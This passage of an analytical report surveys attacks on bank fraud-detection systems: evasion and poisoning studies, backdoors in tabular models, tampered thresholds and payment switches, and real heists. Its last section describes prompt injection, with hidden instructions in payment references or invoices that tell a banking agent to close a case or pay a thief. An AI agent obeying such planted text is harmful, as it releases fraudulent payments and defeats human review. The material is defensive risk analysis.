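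| Dataset | Filtered afterwards | Repaired during the attack | Repaired, with fields frozen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lending Club loans | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS online payments | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov simulated payments | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

The attack changed no decisions on the 2013 card payments, where anonymisation leaves no meaningful validity rules to check.

For the loan model, filtering left fewer than four successful attacks, while an attacker who followed the rules from the start had 2,832. Someone who tested the model only by filtering would conclude that it was safe, when the attacking program was just bad at producing valid records. The 2,832 figure concerns loan default, so it is not evidence about payments.

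On the IEEE-CIS payments, freezing the fields that an attacker can't change cut successful attacks from 93.7 to 4.3. Zeng and colleagues attribute the contrast with the loan model to how much each model relies on features that the attacker can change. The loan model relies on the income that borrowers report and the amount they choose to borrow. The payment model relies more on the platform's internal data, which a thief can't edit.

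Freezing fields increased the number of successful attacks on the loans because it stopped the program from making invalid changes. The share of changed decisions that were valid rose from 73% to 100%. The total number of changed decisions works out to about 2,830 in both cases, so freezing didn't make the attack any stronger.

The test sets are small because the researchers took a tenth of each dataset and tested on a fifth of that, leaving about 26,800 loans and 11,800 IEEE-CIS payments. The 2,832 successes on loans are about 11% of the loans tested, while the 93.7 and 4.3 successes on IEEE-CIS are 0.8% and 0.04% of the payments tested. The test set for the 2013 card data contains only about ten frauds. The counts include changes in either direction, so some "successes" may be honest payments that the model newly classed as fraud.

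The 4.3 figure also doesn't show that payment models are safe. The limit on changes is so tight that repairing a record always restores its original category, so the simulated attacker could never switch to another type of product or card, although a real thief often can. Zeng and colleagues also didn't run a frozen-field attack on gradient-boosted trees by themselves, although these are the most common type of model in UK finance. Their main attack needs a model whose output changes smoothly, and the output of decision trees changes in jumps.

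### Which defences helped

Adversarial training had the best results of the defences in FraudBench. During training, the developers attack the model by altering records, then also train it on the altered records with their correct labels. The model learns to classify slightly disguised fraud as fraud.

Zeng and colleagues measured defences by how well the model still ranked frauds (or defaults) above legitimate cases under attack, with 1 being a perfect score. On the three datasets with constraints, the attacker had to produce valid records and couldn't change the frozen fields.

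| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping extreme values | Averaging several models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lending Club loans | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| IEEE-CIS online payments | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Sparkov simulated payments | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| 2013 card payments | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |

Adversarial training helped on all three constrained datasets. It helped most on the loans, where the adversarially trained model did at least as well under attack as the unprotected model did before any attack (0.308). The 2013 results varied so much between runs that the differences in the last row mean little.

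Clipping replaces any value more than three standard deviations from the mean with the nearest value inside that range. It predictably failed, since the attack moved numerical features by only a tenth of a standard deviation and rarely needed extreme values. Clipping can also hide information by making a payment fifty times the usual amount look much less unusual.

Averaging the fraud probabilities from three different models gave the best score on the 2013 card data but very poor scores on the other two payment datasets. A bank therefore shouldn't assume that several models are safer than one just because they differ.

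The researchers tested adversarial training against the same type of attack, with the same limit on changes, that they had used to train the model, so an attacker who makes a few large changes instead of many small ones might still get through. Kireev and colleagues found that training which treats every fraud as equally important can leave a model weaker against attackers who concentrate on the most valuable payments. They got better results when they gave more protection to payments that offered the attacker a larger gain.

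Lunghi and colleagues are working on another idea, which is to make the model rely more on features that the attacker can't see or change. The IEEE-CIS results suggest that this could work well, but it might make the model worse at catching ordinary fraud, since the amount and the type of shop are useful evidence even though a thief can choose them.

### When evasion becomes a mass approval

Evasion leads to mass approvals only if the same payment pattern works on many accounts before the bank retrains the model or adds a rule against it.

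A thief who finds a better payment pattern can take much more from each card. Suppose he can keep using a card until the bank declines a payment, and each payment passes with probability p. He then makes an average of p / (1 − p) successful payments per card. At the example bank, where 20% of ordinary frauds pass, that is 0.25 payments per card. At a 97% pass rate, it is about 32. With 1,000 cards and €100 payments, his takings would rise about 130-fold, from €25,000 to €3.2 million, even though the pass rate rises less than fivefold.

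These figures exaggerate the danger, because a run of thirty payments would itself look suspicious, many cards would reach their limits, and some cardholders would notice. But they show why a bank should worry far more about a pattern that nearly always works than about one that works slightly better than usual.

FRAUD-RLA's results for the neural network suggest that one pattern can work on many accounts, because the hidden histories differed from one attempt to the next. But real customers differ in how predictable they are. *FRAUDability* (Doytshman, Momiyama and colleagues, 2023) studied more than 500,000 users of an online shopping platform and found that fraud detectors protected some accounts much better than others. The detectors missed between 92% and 98% of the study's specially shaped frauds. Choosing the poorly protected accounts raised the simulated attacker's success rate by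 a further 19% and his takings by 30%. To choose them, he needed access to a set of compromised accounts and some record of their past activity.

An attacker with many accounts can therefore skip the difficult ones, so a pattern doesn't have to work on every account. The bank can use the same scores to decide which customers need an extra identity check or a lower threshold.

The bank's chance of stopping the attack in time depends partly on how many of the attacker's payments are declined. On the simulated payments, his first 1,000 attempts would produce about 750 declines from the random forest but only about 70 from the neural network. The example bank declines almost 1,200 payments in an ordinary hour. An extra 750 within an hour would be hard to miss, but an extra 70 would look like normal variation. A bank using the neural network, the more vulnerable model, would therefore get less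 warning and might have to wait for customers to complain. The attacker could hide the declines by spreading his attempts over several days, but the bank might then update its model before he had finished learning.

Large-scale evasion looks possible but hard to carry out against a well-designed payment system. The best evidence for the danger is that the neural networks failed almost completely against an attacker who couldn't see account histories, and that a live system accepted six altered frauds. The random forest's results on simulated payments suggest that evasion is harder, as does the sharp fall in successful attacks on IEEE-CIS once the attacker could change only what a thief can change. None of these papers documents criminals using such a program against a working bank. A convincing test would run a learning attacker against gradient-boosted trees with realistic thresholds, account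 histories and blocked cards, but none of these studies does all of this.

A successful pattern may also cause harm after the attack ends. The same payments may get past similar models at other firms, and the bank's next model may be trained on unreported frauds as if they were legitimate payments.

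## Poisoning: corrupting what the model learns

Poisoning means deliberately putting errors into a model's training data, for example by getting a bank to record frauds as legitimate payments. Poisoning changes the model's later decisions, including those about customers the attacker has never dealt with, whereas evasion leaves the model as it is.

### The retraining loop

Suppose a thief has taken over a bank account whose owner usually sends transfers of about €200.

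1. The thief sends €300 to an account he controls, at an hour when the owner often makes payments.
2. The model approves the transfer. Nobody complains, so the bank records it as legitimate.
3. The bank retrains the model on its recent payments, including this one.
4. The new model gives slightly lower fraud scores to similar transfers, so the thief tries €500.
5. If that passes too, it enters the next round of training, and the thief raises the amount again.

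A thief can poison the model without access to the bank's systems. *AdvBench*, Biarese's 2022–23 master's thesis, points out that any successful evasion also poisons the model if the bank retrains it periodically.

The loop depends on fraud labels arriving late. *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, a 2015 talk by Michael Manapat about fraud detection at the payment firm Stripe, allows about 60 days for them to arrive. A bank that retrains every week on all its payments would train eight new models in that time. Once the victim complains, the bank can correct the labels and retrain, but by then the money is usually gone.

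A fraudulent payment that is approved can also help the thief before the model is retrained, because it becomes part of the account's history. After fraudulent transfers of €300 and €500, the customer's recent average is higher, so a €700 transfer looks less unusual.

### Simulated thefts at an Italian bank

*Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) is the main study of this loop on real bank data. It used two sets of transfers from one Italian bank. The simulated attacker trained his own detector on 588,211 transactions from 2012–13, then attacked detectors that worked on 475,767 transactions from 2014–15. About 1% of the transactions in each set were frauds, most of them artificial because the bank could supply only about 600 real ones.

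The attack lasted two months and targeted thirty customers. The attacker could watch their payments and send transfers from their accounts, as banking malware would allow. He tested each planned fraud on his own detector and lowered the amount until the fraud passed. If the bank flagged even one fraud on an account, he lost that account. Otherwise he waited for the bank to retrain its model, which it did every week or every two weeks, and then tried larger amounts. In the greediest of his three strategies, he raised the amounts by up to 175% at a time.

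The researchers tested the attacker at three levels of knowledge. At the lowest, he knew nothing about the bank's detector and had only some of his victims' past transactions. At the middle level, he also knew the detector's features and the retraining schedule. At the highest, he had an exact copy of the detector. The table shows how much he stole with the greedy strategy when the bank retrained every two weeks, averaged over three runs. The "defended" columns show the results with the researchers' countermeasure.

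| Detector | No knowledge | No knowledge, defended | Full knowledge | Full knowledge, defended |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random forest | €65,107 | €4,330 | €347,093 | €126,509 |
| Random forest plus anomaly detector | €62,549 | €54,517 | €279,612 | €210,141 |
| Gradient boosting (XGBoost) | €264,530 | €0 | €468,046 | €146,059 |
| Neural network | €273,443 | €151,071 | €488,120 | €374,888 |
| Logistic regression | €238,913 | €36,243 | €871,092 | €360,892 |
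| Support vector machine | €349,876 | €30,637 | €1,029,231 | €161,967 |

Without the countermeasure, an attacker who knew nothing about the detector lost between 54% and 91% of the accounts, depending on the detector and his strategy. Knowing the features and the schedule did not consistently help him, but the detector never caught an attacker who had an exact copy of it.

The attacker also corrupted very little data. Based on the published rates, only about 55 to 115 of his frauds got through in each run, except when he had full knowledge.

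It is less clear that these few frauds changed the models much. Paladini and colleagues didn't run the same attack against a detector that never retrained. The attacker planned to keep raising the amounts, so his takings could have grown because the detector was lenient or because his earlier frauds had changed the accounts' histories. Weekly and two-weekly retraining also gave similar results in most cases.

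In a 2021–22 master's thesis, *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Ventura tested eight detectors on the same bank's data. An attacker with full knowledge stole about four to six times as much from domestic customers when the bank retrained weekly instead of every two weeks. This effect seems stronger, but the attacker struck once per retraining cycle, so weekly retraining also gave him twice as many rounds in which to raise the amounts. When he knew nothing about the detector and attacked weekly regardless of the bank's schedule, that schedule made little difference. The stolen sums are also unrealistic, at up to €11 million from no more than 15 people.

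Two other features of Paladini and colleagues' simulation affect the results in opposite directions. The victims never notice the missing money, even though it averages almost €13,000 per account in the worst case where the attacker lacks full knowledge of the detector. Complaints from real victims would break the loop. But the detectors also flagged between 4% and 9% of legitimate transfers, and as in the FRAUD-RLA tests, a more realistic threshold would let more of the frauds through.

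### How the countermeasure worked

Paladini and colleagues' countermeasure is a form of adversarial training. The bank takes random legitimate transfers and keeps their amounts and times, which a careful thief would imitate, but replaces details the thief can't easily match, such as the payee's account and the IP address. It then labels the altered transfers that fool a preliminary model as fraud and trains the final model on them.

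The main claim is that this cut losses by up to 100%, and it holds up well for the gradient-boosted model, the most relevant one for banks. That model's losses fell by at least 97% in all six tests in which the attacker lacked full knowledge, and to zero in four of them. When the attacker had full knowledge, losses fell by 69% to 81%. Losses fell much less for the random forest combined with an anomaly detector, and in one test they rose by 32%.

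The defence worked mainly by catching the first frauds. Once the attacker got a fraud into the training data, his takings sometimes grew faster than before. The same researchers designed the attack and the defence, and they left attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

The countermeasure also raised false alarms by 13% to 83%, depending on the detector. A similar rise at the example bank would add about 2,700 to 16,500 false declines a day, costing €13,000 to €83,000.

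Paladini and colleagues also tried removing unusual records before training. This gave no consistent benefit, because the frauds imitated the victims' normal behaviour.

The best defence depends on the attack. In 2025, simulations at Politecnico di Milano compared six defences against two kinds of poisoning, again with an Italian bank's transfers. The best defence against one attack cut losses by 28% on average, while a different defence cut losses from the other attack by 56%. The second defence stopped almost all the losses when the attacker had limited knowledge, but only 13% when the attacker knew everything.

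### Teaching a model to reject honest customers

An attacker could also try to make a model reject legitimate payments, for example by buying from a shop with his own cards and then reporting the purchases as fraud.

Suppose the model judged payments only by the shop. The shop receives N payments, of which a share f are really fraudulent, and the attacker adds k purchases and reports them all. The model then learns that the shop's fraud rate is

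(f × N + k) / (N + k).

This exceeds the bank's threshold t when

k > N × (t − f) / (1 − t).

To pass the example bank's threshold of 4.8%, an attacker needs 98 false reports against a shop with 2,000 payments a month of €100 each and a true fraud rate of 0.1%, or about 49,000 against a retailer with a million payments. Small shops, regions and customer groups are therefore much more exposed than large ones. Real models weigh many features together, which would weaken the effect, and 98 disputes against one small shop ought to attract attention.

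The harm could continue after the false reports stop. Payments that go through without complaints are evidence that the shop is honest, but the bank sees few of them once it declines most of the shop's payments.

False reports can spread beyond one bank. In 2021, Stripe advertised that its fraud product used fraud reports and early dispute notices from card networks and banks. A shared blocklist could spread an error faster, because an entry takes effect as soon as other firms load the list, without retraining.

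The attacker could also do this without false labels. If he makes many clumsy attempts with stolen cards, all with delivery addresses in one district, investigators will correctly label the attempts as fraud, and the model may learn to rate everyone who lives there as high-risk. A model trained on the latest alerts would be especially vulnerable because its training sample is small.

The evidence that these attacks would work on payments is indirect. Paladini et al. and Ventura studied only wrongful approvals. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, warns that inverted labels could make a credit model deny legitimate borrowers, but presents this only as a possibility.

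The closest test of corrupted fraud labels used insurance claims rather than payments. *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025) reports that poisoning cut the share of fraudulent claims a model caught from 88% to 47%. According to the survey, the attack changed only 5% of the labels. Accuracy fell from 97.2% to 74.5%, and the published scores imply that the poisoned model wrongly flagged about a fifth of the honest claims. This suggests that random label errors can cause wrongful rejections as well as wrongful approvals. But the scores from before the attack imply that about 8% of the claims were fraudulent, while those from after it imply about 20%, so the exact size of the damage is doubtful.

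Changing 5% of the labels would also be very hard for an outsider, because at the example bank it would mean changing the labels on 500,000 payments a day. It would be much easier for an insider who could edit the label database.

### Backdoors

A backdoor is a pattern hidden in the training data that later makes the model give an answer the attacker has chosen. For example, a model might approve any payment that combines a certain amount, hour and type of shop, however suspicious its other features. The attacker wants two things:

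- For an ordinary payment, the poisoned model decides as a clean one would.
- For a payment with the pattern, called the trigger, it always gives the chosen answer.

The first condition makes a backdoor hard to find, because the model passes the usual accuracy tests. Researchers have built similar attacks on malware detectors. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes one that makes a detector treat particular types of malware as harmless but still recognise the rest.

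Backdoors also work on data in rows and columns, the form in which fraud models receive payments. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) tested four public datasets, one of them about loans. When the trigger was a single feature set to a value outside its normal range, poisoning 3% of the training records made the attack succeed almost every time in all but one case. A data check could catch such a value. A less obvious trigger set three features to their most common values, a combination that appeared in none of the clean records. In most cases, this attack also succeeded almost every time with 3% or less of the records poisoned.

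Some of the same researchers later attacked models trained on the 2013 card payments also used in the evasion studies. In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) poisoned 1% of the data. They report that at least 99.7% of payments with the trigger then received the chosen label, whether "fraud" or "legitimate", with almost no loss of accuracy on payments without it. The attack also worked on XGBoost when the researchers designed the trigger on a different model.

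The result for the "legitimate" label is weaker than it looks. According to *SecureBank* (2025), the dataset contains 284,807 payments, of which only 492 are frauds, so a model without a backdoor would classify more than 99.8% of payments as legitimate. Tajalli and colleagues report success rates of 99.85% to 100% for this label. Figures such as 99.86% suggest that their test included payments that were already legitimate. If it did, most of that success would have occurred without a backdoor.

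The result for "fraud", which corresponds to mass rejection, is much more convincing, because a normal model would classify very few of these payments as fraud. But poisoning 1% of the data towards "fraud" adds about 2,800 false frauds to 492 real ones, so anyone who checked the overall fraud rate would see it rise about sevenfold.

Both studies assume that the attacker can edit the training data. This is plausible if a bank outsources training, buys data or has a dishonest employee, but much less plausible if the attacker can only make payments. The example bank handles about 300 million payments a month, so 1% of them would be 3 million. The attacker would also have to reproduce the trigger in a real payment, which is difficult if it involves account history or the anonymised features of the card dataset.

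Technical checks for backdoors have had mixed results. Pleiter and colleagues had the most success with Spectral Signatures, which looks for training records that leave unusual traces in a model's internal calculations. An attacker who adapted to this method could usually evade it. Tajalli and colleagues report that their attack did so in over 78% of cases. Banks therefore have good reason to control who can change their training data.

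### Protecting the training data

The first step is to record where each label came from, when it arrived and what evidence supported it. If a bank later discovers that a group of customers filed false reports, it can remove those labels and retrain. The record should also separate payments that someone has confirmed as legitimate from those the bank only assumes are legitimate, since poisoning through the retraining loop relies on the second kind. These records make poisoning easier to undo but don't prevent it, and the bank has to store more data, keep old training sets and pay for extra retraining.

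A bank can also limit how much any one source influences the model. If it counted only ten of the 98 false reports because they came from linked accounts, the small shop's apparent fraud rate would be about 0.6% instead of 4.8%. But real fraud also comes in clusters. When thieves break into a shop's database, many honest customers report fraud at the same shop, and a strict limit would slow the bank's response. Attackers may also hide the links between their accounts.

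Delaying the use of fresh labels gives victims time to complain. If the bank waited 60 days before treating an unreported payment as legitimate, none of the frauds in Paladini and colleagues' two-month attack would have entered the training data as legitimate until the attack was almost over. But the model would be two months behind customers' habits. If the bank delayed only the "legitimate" labels and used fraud reports at once, the most recent training data would consist entirely of reported frauds. The model might then learn to flag anything new as fraud, such as a payment from a phone that has just gone on sale. False fraud reports would also take effect immediately.

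The last defence is to approve a small random share of the payments that the model would decline. Manapat proposed this as a way to get training data that the model's decisions haven't distorted. In his example, the system lets through 5% of these payments and counts each one twenty times to represent those it blocked. If a model has wrongly learned to reject a shop, some of its customers' payments will still go through, and the lack of complaints will show that the model is wrong.

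This is expensive. At the example bank, 5% of a day's declines is about 1,400 payments, including 400 frauds that cost €40,000. The bank saves about €5,000 by serving the other 1,000 customers, so the net cost is €35,000 a day. A 1% sample would cost about €7,000 a day but provide a fifth as much data. The bank would also need to exclude large payments and instant transfers, because criminals could otherwise keep trying until one got through. With those payments excluded, the bank would learn nothing about how well the model judges them.

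Sampling from the declines is still an efficient way to find frauds. Stripe's *How we built it* puts fraud at about one payment in 1,000, so a random sample of all payments would need about 400,000 payments to include 400 frauds. But sampling declines won't catch the thief in the retraining loop, whose payments the model already approves. To find those, the bank has to pay investigators to review a random sample of approved payments.

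## Tampering with the rules, data feeds and software around the model

A bank can lose control of its payment decisions even when its fraud model works correctly. Every payment also passes through the same data feeds, thresholds, rules and software, so one wrong number or altered program can immediately change every later decision.

Many such changes are accidents, such as an engineer mistyping a threshold. A thief who makes the same change on purpose causes the same effect but is ready to exploit it.

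### Thresholds and allowlists

The example bank declines a €100 payment when its fraud score is above 0.048, or 4.8%. Scores run from 0 to 1, so if someone mistakenly enters the threshold as 4.8, no score can exceed it and the bank approves everything. If a programmer instead starts reporting scores as percentages but leaves the threshold at 0.048, the bank declines every payment with a fraud probability above 0.048%, which would include a great many honest ones. An operator would see declines fall from about nineteen a minute to zero in the first case, and jump into the hundreds or thousands in the second.

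A careful criminal would change less, for example by switching off the threshold only for transfers to one country. If those transfers make up 1% of the bank's payments and the bank normally declines them at its average rate, total declines would fall from 27,980 a day to about 27,700, which nobody is likely to notice.

Visa's *Targeted Financial Institution Attacks* (2018) describes thieves who infected bank administrators' computers and used that access to alter fraud levels and withdrawal limits. They could then withdraw large amounts of cash with counterfeit cards that carried valid data. Changing both settings made sense because a lenient fraud check helps a thief little if each card is still limited to a few hundred euros. The bank's logs would probably have recorded the changes as made by an authorized administrator.

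An allowlist names payees, customers or devices whose payments skip some or all of the fraud checks. A bank might list the tax office or an employer that pays thousands of wages at once. A thief who adds his own account makes his payments more likely to be approved. The operator is less likely to notice this than a changed threshold, because the thief's payments may never receive a score and the bank's other payments go through or fail as before. The best clue is a payee that suddenly receives far more money than it used to.

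Deleting an entry has the opposite effect. If the employer drops off the list by mistake, the bank sees 20,000 transfers leave one account within minutes, which looks like theft. The operator would see a burst of declined payments, all from the same payer.

### Data feeds that return blanks or defaults

A model scores the data it receives whether or not that data is true. Suppose one feed reports whether the customer has used a device before, and that feed breaks. The software around the model may fill the gap with a default value so that payments can continue. Many decision-tree models also accept missing values and send them down a preset branch. In either case, nothing crashes and the model returns a score as quickly as usual.

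Whether the fault leads to approvals or rejections depends on the default. Suppose 95% of honest payments come from a familiar device, but only 20% of frauds do. A new device is then 0.80 / 0.05 = 16 times as common among frauds as among honest payments, while a familiar device is only 0.20 / 0.95 = 0.21 times as common. If the model combines this feature independently with the others, replacing "familiar" with "new" multiplies the odds of fraud by

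16 / 0.21 ≈ 76.

If the default is "new", an honest €100 payment from a familiar phone that would have scored 0.07% now scores about 5.1%, and the bank declines it. If the default is "familiar", a fraudulent payment from a new device that would have scored 50% now scores 1.3%, and the bank approves it. Among frauds from new devices, the bank then stops only those that would have scored above 79%.

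The operator's screens could be misleading in both cases, because the servers are up and response times are normal. The clearest sign is an input feature that has the same value for every payment when it normally varies. A bank that watches only its decline rate will notice the "new" default within minutes, but it might mistake the effect of the "familiar" default for a quiet day.

An attacker who controlled the feed could choose the default that suited him, or return false values only for his own payments. The second option would leave the feature looking normal overall.

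### A supplier's new model

A bank that buys its fraud model from a supplier also has to trust the supplier's updates. Even a better model can cause trouble if its scores mean something different. Suppose a new version doubles every payment's score, and the bank keeps its threshold for declining payments at 4.8%. The bank would then decline payments that the old version scored at 2.4% or more.

If 30,000 payments a day fall between the two figures, the number of declines more than doubles, to about 58,000. Perhaps 1,000 of the additional declines are frauds, and stopping them saves the bank €100,000. The other 29,000 are legitimate payments, and declining them costs the bank €145,000. A fraud team that judged the update only by the fraud it caught would see missed frauds fall by half and consider the update a success. If the new version halved the scores instead, the bank would let through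 frauds it used to stop, and complaints about declined payments would fall.

Timing can help the operator find the cause, because the problem begins when the new version goes live. But if the supplier runs the model on its own computers, the bank may not know that the version has changed. Other customers of the same supplier may have the same problem at the same time.

A criminal who got into the supplier's systems could do this deliberately, or install a model with a backdoor. The American government has warned that a North Korean hacking group sometimes reaches banks by first breaking into organisations that have access to them, though the warning is about robberies in general rather than fraud models.

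### Forged approvals at the payment switch

Whoever controls a bank's payment switch, which carries the answers to authorisation requests, can ignore the fraud score. In thefts that the American government calls FASTCash, hackers working for North Korea used bank switches to approve withdrawals from cash machines. They had targeted banks in Africa and Asia since at least late 2016, according to *HIDDEN COBRA* (2018), an alert from the American cybersecurity agency, CISA.

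The hackers probably got into the banks through phishing emails to employees, then used genuine login details to reach the switch. There they installed software that checked incoming requests for particular card numbers. When it found one, the software sent the cash machine an approval the bank had never given. Analysts believe it also stopped the bank's real refusals from leaving the switch.

Most of the accounts had little activity or a zero balance, so even a simple balance check should have stopped the withdrawals. A better fraud model would not have helped, because the forged answer replaced the bank's decision.

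The software left other cards alone, so an operator watching the fraud model would have seen normal scores and a normal decline rate. The evidence was a mismatch between the approvals that left the switch and the decisions in the bank's own records, which a bank finds only by comparing the two.

CISA cites an unnamed partner's estimate that the hackers stole tens of millions of dollars. Accomplices withdrew cash simultaneously from ATMs in more than 30 countries in one 2017 incident, and in 23 countries in another in 2018. Once the cash is withdrawn, there is no receiving account to freeze.

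A later alert, CISA's *FASTCash 2.0*, reports that the group had extended the method to switches running on Windows and to the processors that handle payments between banks. It puts the group's attempted thefts since 2015 at nearly $2 billion, a total that covers every kind of bank robbery the group tried, including those that failed.

The same alert shows how an attack aimed at false approvals can end in rejections. After an attempted FASTCash theft in 2018, a bank in Africa could not restore normal service at cash machines and shop terminals for almost two months. CISA doesn't explain the delay, but the group often leaves destructive software behind, and a bank that has lost control of its switch has to make sure the switch is clean before relying on it again. The disruption may have harmed the bank's customers more than the theft would have.

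### The Pix thefts of 2025

Brazil's central bank runs Pix, an instant payment system that handled almost 80 billion transactions in 2025. Smaller banks and payment firms often connect to it through a technology provider. In the early hours of 30 June 2025, thieves used the systems of one such provider, C&M Software, to send hundreds of fraudulent transfers.

The thieves had prepared for weeks. In May, a C&M employee entered commands that gave them remote access, according to *The Perfect Storm* by LACNIC, the Latin American internet registry. On 11 June someone registered a payment company that later received R$45 million of the stolen money. Police arrested an outsourced C&M worker, who confessed to helping the thieves (Correio Braziliense, 2025). C&M blamed deception and the misuse of valid credentials, not a flaw in its software, according to BTW Media's *Pix After Hours*.

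The thieves took the money from the reserve accounts that banks and payment firms hold to settle their Pix transfers, instead of breaking into individual customers' accounts. Even if the transfers had passed through a fraud model that compares each payment with a customer's habits, the model would have had little customer history to compare them with.

The total loss took months to become clear. BMP, one of the firms affected, first announced a loss of R$400 million but reported R$541 million to the police, according to LACNIC's *Ataque billonario al sistema financiero brasileño* (2025). The authorities later put the total for all the victims at more than R$813 million, or about $151 million, according to The Brazilian Report. LACNIC's English account uses the phrase "billions of reais", which looks like an exaggeration.

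If there were fewer than a thousand transfers, as "hundreds" implies, they averaged more than R$800,000 each. In 2025, 71% of Pix transactions were for R$100 or less, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório de Gestão do Pix* (2026). The thieves didn't need many payments because their access let them make very large ones, at least until the central bank capped such transfers that September.

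BMP said that no client was affected and that its collateral covered the whole loss, according to *Ataque bilionário ao sistema financeiro* (2025), a report by the security firm Apura Cyber Intelligence. The thieves had begun converting the money into cryptocurrency, but by 3 July BMP had recovered R$160 million, which is 40% of the loss it announced or 30% of the loss it reported to the police. Either share is high for Pix. Users who disputed fraudulent transfers in 2025 got back an average of 9.3% of the money through the official refund procedure, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Mecanismo Especial de Devolução (MED)*.

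The central bank stopped the theft by cutting C&M off. In a statement quoted by Correio Braziliense (2025), the bank said that it had ordered C&M to disconnect its client institutions and that the bank's own systems were unaffected. Apura Cyber Intelligence reports that the disconnection disrupted Pix at almost 300 institutions. In *BTG Pactual suspends Pix following USD 18 million hacking attack*, the payments news site The Paypers counts at least eight institutions among the victims, so most of those that lost service probably lost no money. As in the PayPal incident, the authorities and banks couldn't separate good payments from bad in time, so they stopped both.

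Two months later, on 29 August, thieves attacked another provider, Sinqia. They made about R$710 million in unauthorised transfers from two client institutions, according to a regulatory filing by Sinqia's parent company, Evertec, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Brazilian Fintech Giant Sinqia Reveals $130m Heist Attempt*.

The authorities did much better this time. Insurance Journal's *Cyberattack on Evertec’s Sinqia Hits HSBC, Others in Brazil* (2025) cites a report in the newspaper *O Globo* that the thieves tried to take about R$380 million from HSBC and that the central bank blocked R$350 million. If all of the blocked money was HSBC's, the central bank saved 92% of what the thieves tried to take from the bank. The blocked money is about half of the later total of R$710 million, though the authorities may have stopped more after the first reports. HSBC said that no customer funds were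 affected. Sinqia kept its Pix service offline until the central bank had reviewed it, so legitimate payments again had to go by another route or wait.

Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório Integrado do Banco Central 2025* counts 76 significant cyber incidents reported by financial firms in 2025, up 29% on 2024. It classes 39 of them as frauds, up from nine the year before, and attributes 27 to technology failures, which leaves ten unexplained. The attackers recruited employees of technology providers, tricked people into giving up credentials, and altered messages at the point where the software signs them.

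The last method is especially relevant to automated decisions. A digital signature proves that a message came from a particular institution and hasn't changed since it was signed, but not that the message was correct at the time. If a thief changes the payee just before the software signs the message, the payment system receives a false instruction with a valid signature and would normally carry it out. If a fraud model had already approved the payment, its approval would have been based on the original payee.

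FASTCash and the Pix thefts show that criminals can get into the systems around payment decisions, can find insiders to help them, and prefer to forge the final decision when they can. Neither case involved an attack on an AI model, so they provide no evidence that such models are easy to fool. But a bank that replaces its old rules with an excellent model still depends on the same switches, credentials and suppliers.

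### Agents that read text

Banks are now considering using language-model agents. Some can read a fraud alert, look up the customer's history and recommend what to do. Others can read an invoice and prepare the payment. Both kinds have to read text that strangers wrote, so outsiders can influence them without breaking into anything.

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in that text. A language model processes the bank's instructions and the material it has to examine as one stream of words, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which words to follow as instructions. A thief might write in a transfer's reference field that the bank has already verified the payment and that the reviewing agent should close the case. He could also put the instruction in an uploaded invoice, in white letters on a white background, so that the agent reads it but a person doesn't see it.

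The damage depends mainly on what the agent is allowed to do. In a hypothetical attack, criminals send 1,000 payments of €500 that the fraud model flags, each containing a hidden instruction, and the agent obeys one in five. If the agent can release payments itself, 200 get through, worth €100,000. If it can only advise, and a human reviewer rejects nine in ten of its bad recommendations, 20 get through, worth €10,000.

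That difference disappears if the reviewer always agrees with the agent, because the agent is then releasing payments in practice, although its official role is to advise. A reviewer with 300 cases to close in a morning may read only the agent's summary, which is the part the thief has influenced.

A low success rate is not very reassuring either, because the thief can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

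1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

With s = 5% and n = 20, that is 64%. The formula treats the attempts as independent, but copies of an agent usually run on the same model with the same instructions, so wording that has worked once will probably work on many more cases. Prompt injection could therefore lead to a mass approval. A thief who tries it without knowing how the agent works will leave a trail of strange payment references, which the bank could search for.

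The reviewing agent sees only payments that the fraud model has flagged, or a sample of the others, so fooling it doesn't help with a payment the model would approve anyway. This also limits the number of payments at risk. But a bank that no longer has to pay a person for every review may send far more cases to the agent, which would put more payments at risk.

An agent that starts payments creates a different problem, because a thief can exploit it without tampering with the bank. A hidden instruction could make a company's agent send the money for a real invoice to the thief's account. The bank's fraud model may have little reason to stop the payment, since it comes from the company's usual computer and login, for a plausible amount, and only the payee is new. A thief could send the same invoice to thousands of companies that use the same agent.

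Few firms in the British authorities' 2026 survey expected to let agents initiate payments, but their customers may adopt such agents sooner.

Prompt injection could also cause rejections. Someone who wanted to harm a shop could send it many tiny payments with references that mention drugs or stolen cards. An agent that reads the shop's account history might then recommend freezing the account. The references wouldn't need to contain instructions, because the misleading evidence alone could lead the agent to that recommendation.

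### How the routes compare

| Route | Access needed | When it takes effect | Payments it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Stolen cards or accounts | At once, after some trial payments | The attacker's own |
| Poisoning | Accounts to pay from, or the training data | After the next retraining, often a week or more | Any that resemble the poisoned ones |
| Altered settings, feeds or switches | Credentials of an administrator or supplier | From the next payment | All that pass through the altered part |
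| Prompt injection | A way to put text in front of an agent | When the agent reads it | Those the agent handles |

Tampering with the rules, data feeds or software around a model requires more access than the other attacks, but a criminal who has that access doesn't need to understand machine learning. The thieves at C&M needed one cooperative employee and a few hundred transfers, while the simulated attacker in FRAUD-RLA used up to 4,000 attempted frauds to learn what a model would accept.

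The difference is even greater for someone who wants to cause rejections. In the earlier poisoning example, an attacker needed 98 false fraud reports to make a model reject one small shop's payments. With access to the bank's settings, he could block the shop by adding one line to a list, or reject every customer's payments by changing one number.

Altered settings are easier to repair than a poisoned model. Once the bank finds the altered threshold, it can restore the old one in seconds, while a poisoned model needs corrected labels and retraining. But the bank must also find out how the attacker got in, or they can change the threshold again.

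## Why the risk is called structural, premise by premise

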